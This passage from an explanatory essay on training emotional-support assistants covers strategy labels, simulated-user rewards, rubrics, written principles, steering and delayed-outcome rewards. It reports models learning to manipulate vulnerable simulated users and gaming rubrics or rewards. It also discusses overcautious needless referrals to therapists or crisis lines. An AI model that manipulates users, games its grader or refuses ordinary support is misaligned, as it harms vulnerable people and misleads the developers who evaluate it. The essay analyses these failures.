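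A model trained on this data first predicts a strategy and then writes a reply that uses it. People who chatted with different versions preferred the one that predicted its strategy to the one that picked one at random, so timing seems to matter. In principle, this method teaches the model to choose a strategy according to the situation, because the right label depends on what the person has said so far.

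However, the labels record what a crowdworker did, which may not have been the best thing to do. They also don't match the strategies that matter most here, since acceptance and distraction have no labels and affirming someone's strengths shares a label with reassurance. The distress ratings came at the end of the chat, so using them to select good conversations has the same weakness as using other quick ratings.

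Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, tested large language models on ESConv and found that each relied heavily on certain strategies, even when the conversation called for another. Models with stronger preferences gave less effective support. Asking a model to criticise and improve its own reply didn't solve this, but adding a separate planner trained to choose the strategy helped. The models in that study are now old, but Notsu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in newer ones, which explained and advised far more often than they asked questions.

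Training an assistant to imitate conversations may teach it to favour certain strategies. If suggestions follow questions in most of the training conversations, a model that always makes a suggestion after a question will often match them without having to learn the exceptions.

Better examples might prevent this. Developers could include the user's midnight message several times, changing one fact each time, such as whether the user can still appeal. A model that always planned or always comforted would then get most of the examples wrong. But somebody has to write the right answers, and research on matching strategies to situations in daily life offers little guidance. If developers rewarded the model for predicting the correct label, it could also learn to give the right label to a reply that doesn't fit it, for example by ending with "Does that make sense?" and counting that as a question.

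### Rewards from simulated users

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies instead of someone else's. Peisong Wang and colleagues at Tencent applied it to emotional support in *RLVER* (2025). A second language model plays a user with a personality, a background and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, the second model estimates how that user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score is the reward, and training makes replies that lead to high scores more likely.

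The training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of supportive conversations, and the model kept most of its ability in maths and coding. But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so some of the gain may come from learning what simulated users like. Measuring how much would require a test with real users.

Versions of the model that reasoned before replying became better at empathy and insight, while versions that replied directly tended towards practical action. Both were trained with the same reward, so the reward evidently didn't establish which kind of help was better. Training with moderately demanding simulated users sometimes produced stronger models than training with more demanding ones.

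The simulated users' hidden goals are the most promising part of RLVER's method for teaching an assistant to choose a strategy. If one user wants to vent and another wants advice, the model has to infer what each one wants. But the reward still depends on how the user feels when the conversation ends, so the method does not favor coaching over reassurance.

A successor, *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025), looks further ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after a given reply and training a reward model on those simulations. This should discourage replies that sound lovely but don't move the conversation forward. However, the simulations cover only the conversation itself, not later events such as the user's meeting with the manager.

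Training on feedback from simulated users can also teach models to manipulate them. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where one of the settings resembled therapy. Some models learned to win approval through manipulation, such as encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, models could learn to identify them and treat everyone else properly.

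Adapting replies to the person is therefore not always an improvement. Those models had learned to adapt, but they did so by manipulating the people least able to resist. A check on average behaviour could easily miss this, so developers need to test separately how models respond to vulnerable users.

Wang's experiment suggests a better reward. After the chat, the simulated user could face a second setback without the assistant, and the reward could depend on how well they recovered. However, the language model playing the user may show that coaching helped only because people commonly believe it does. Developers would need to check the model's predictions against real people, which would mean running much of the experiment the simulation was meant to replace.

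### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, that a person or another model uses to grade a reply. OpenAI's guides to emotional reliance serve a similar purpose. The main advantage of a rubric over a single rating is that it can score validation and endorsement separately.

For the user who has lost a project and hasn't said whether the decision is final, a rubric might look like this. The points are only examples.

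| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the humiliation in a way that fits the message | +2 |
| Presents a guess about the manager's motives as fact | −3 |
| Asks whether the decision is final, or gives advice that works either way | +2 |
| Leaves the user with an idea or a step they can use without the assistant | +2 |
| Encourages the user to return for more comfort | −2 |
| Recommends a therapist with no sign that one is needed | −1 |

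Applying this rubric to every message would teach the assistant only one style. It would also be wrong for the user whose manager mocks people in front of the team, because the assistant should be willing to say that the mocking is wrong. To teach the assistant to choose, experts have to write different criteria for different situations. This is expensive, and the experts may disagree, as Chi and colleagues' trained coders often did about endorsement. Averaging several experts' judgments and leaving out cases on which they are evenly split would help.

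Models can game a rubric by including a sentence for every criterion. The reply then validates the user's feelings, asks a question, offers a plan, mentions a friend and adds a disclaimer, and a tired user has to read all of it. A penalty for length would discourage this. Models can also game the rubric more subtly, by endorsing a user's interpretation in a form the grader misses. "I wonder whether your manager has ever really valued you" makes no explicit claim, but the user may well come away believing that the manager never has. Graders need examples like this one, and experts should regularly read replies that the grader scored highly.

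### Written principles

No set of rubrics can cover everything that upsets people, so a company can instead write general principles and have a model judge replies by them. Anthropic published the original version of this method in 2022 as *Constitutional AI*. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a list of principles, and developers trained it on the rewritten replies. A model then compared pairs of replies by the same principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward.

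Askell and colleagues usually prefer judgement to strict rules, partly because training one behaviour can affect others. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. That lesson could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. This is their current understanding, and it is a reason to explain a rule's purpose when teaching it to a model.

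Principles are well suited to teaching an assistant to choose because the same principle can lead to different answers for different users. For example, "On reflection, would this person endorse relying on the assistant this way?" has different answers for a user who wants a speech written once and a user who asks every night whether they are any good at their job. But a model that grades replies could use a vague principle to justify almost anything. It could approve both endless reassurance, because it shows care, and a brusque refusal to reassure, because it respects independence.

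Examples can make a principle more definite, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. A harder example would be the user with the Friday deadline who writes, "Please, no advice tonight." The planner would ignore the request, and the soother might let the deadline pass. A reasonable reply would offer sympathy and mention Friday in only one sentence.

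A model would probably game this method by repeating its vocabulary. For example, it could end every reply by saying it hopes the user has other people to lean on. A model acting as judge might give it credit each time, even though users would soon stop reading that sentence.

### Steering

A steering vector like the one Kirk and colleagues used takes little compute and is hard for users to undo, but a fixed setting gives every user the same amount of warmth, whether they are bereaved or facing a deadline. It can also change more than the developer intended, as when increasing warmth made their model more sycophantic.

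Developers could vary the setting by having another program assess each message first, turning warmth up for grief and down for a user who keeps seeking reassurance. But they would then have to train that program to choose, which is the original problem. If they trained it with a reward, it might learn to game that reward, a risk that a steering vector alone doesn't have.

Vectors may be more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found directions inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and used them to detect when training was shifting a model's character. Steering a trained model away from a trait reduced the trait but could make the model less capable. Steering the model towards the unwanted trait during training, then stopping afterwards, worked better. Because the steering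 already supplied the trait, training instilled less of it in the model. A developer training an assistant to be more comforting could use these methods to check that it wasn't also learning to flatter.

### Rewards from what happens later

If the point is for people to cope better next week, the obvious approach is to ask them next week. Nobody appears to have done this for emotional support, but the steps are fairly clear:

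1. With users' consent, randomly vary the kind of help they get when they are upset, leaving out anyone at risk.
2. Ask some days later how they handled the next upset, how the original problem turned out, and how much they felt they needed the assistant.
3. Train a reward model to predict those answers from the conversation and the situation.
4. Train the assistant on its predictions, then test the new version in another randomised comparison.

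A study of ordinary advice suggests that this could work. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators saw the simulated consequences of a model's advice before rating it, such as whether a recommended product had the feature the customer wanted. In tests with real people, the resulting model served users' goals better and satisfied them more than a model trained on immediate ratings. The result may not carry over to distress, because it is much easier to simulate whether a television has the right feature than whether someone will feel less ashamed days later.

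A reward based on a delayed outcome can still be a bad one. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the company Chai Research used signs of user engagement to train a reward model for its companion chatbots. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%. Retention is a delayed outcome, but rewarding it would favour an assistant that leaves people needing it more.

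Rewarding an assistant because its users need it less could be just as bad. An unpleasant or useless assistant would score well, because hardly anyone would use it again. The reward therefore has to account for both need and recovery, so that the assistant gets credit when people manage well without it but not when they have given up on it.

Other events during the week can also affect a user's answer, such as the manager reversing the decision or the user's sister calling. With random assignment, these events average out across many users, but they make each user's answer a poor guide to which message helped. People who feel worst may not reply at all, which would make any assistant that drives them away look better than it is. Dropout was high even in the OpenAI and MIT trial, whose participants had signed up for a study.

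Learning when to use each style takes far more data than learning which style is best on average. Suppose coaching helps overall, and the difference in its benefit between solvable and unsolvable problems is half the size of the overall benefit. Detecting that difference takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall benefit. Comparing two groups of users doubles the uncertainty, and the effect is half as large, so the estimate has to be four times as precise. This may be one reason psychologists have had so little success matching strategies to situations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a large enough study, but it would be handling very private information about people at bad moments, and it should let outsiders check the results.

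For now, delayed outcomes are probably more useful for testing an assistant than for training it, because a score becomes a less reliable measure once a model has learned to raise it. A developer could train with rubrics and principles, and use the follow-up questions only to check whether the rubrics were right.

### When the correction goes too far

A model can become less sycophantic and also less pleasant to talk to. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The company said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

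Some of them may have missed being agreed with. Others may have missed the warmth, which OpenAI had no need to remove, because approval, not a warm tone, swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A developer who uses a single measure of "too nice" will tend to reduce both agreement and warmth.

OpenAI has been aware of the difficulty. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company, describes the aim as a default personality that is warm and thoughtful "without seeking to form emotional bonds", and clear about its limits without seeming cold. OpenAI dropped some of the guidance on kindness, curiosity and love for humanity from the newest Model Spec, treating it as guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. "Care" is still one of the five values, so it is too early to say whether models will become colder.

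Needless referral is the other common form of over-correction. The 2025 Model Spec gave "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as an example of how not to begin a reply to someone who had mentioned suicide. The approved reply also gave crisis numbers, but only after responding to what the person said. The same sentence would be worse for a user who feels humiliated about a project, because they don't need a therapist and would feel that they shouldn't have mentioned the humiliation.

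If an assistant often responds to distress with a list of phone numbers, people may learn to leave things out. Someone who notices that the word "hopeless" always produces the list can avoid the word, and the assistant then has less information when they do need a phone number. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with the most signs of suicide risk were also the least keen on replies that gave them resources, so they may learn this the fastest.

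Most of the tests that developers publish would not detect a model that treats every user as dependent. Such a model gets full marks on a test made up only of conversations that show emotional reliance. Developers should add ordinary conversations in which sending the user elsewhere counts as a mistake, and score models on both this error and the failure to recognise reliance. In some of these ordinary conversations, coaching should also count as a mistake. For example, if a user says they have had a rotten day, are seeing a friend about it tomorrow, and would just like a kind word tonight, the assistant should offer one.
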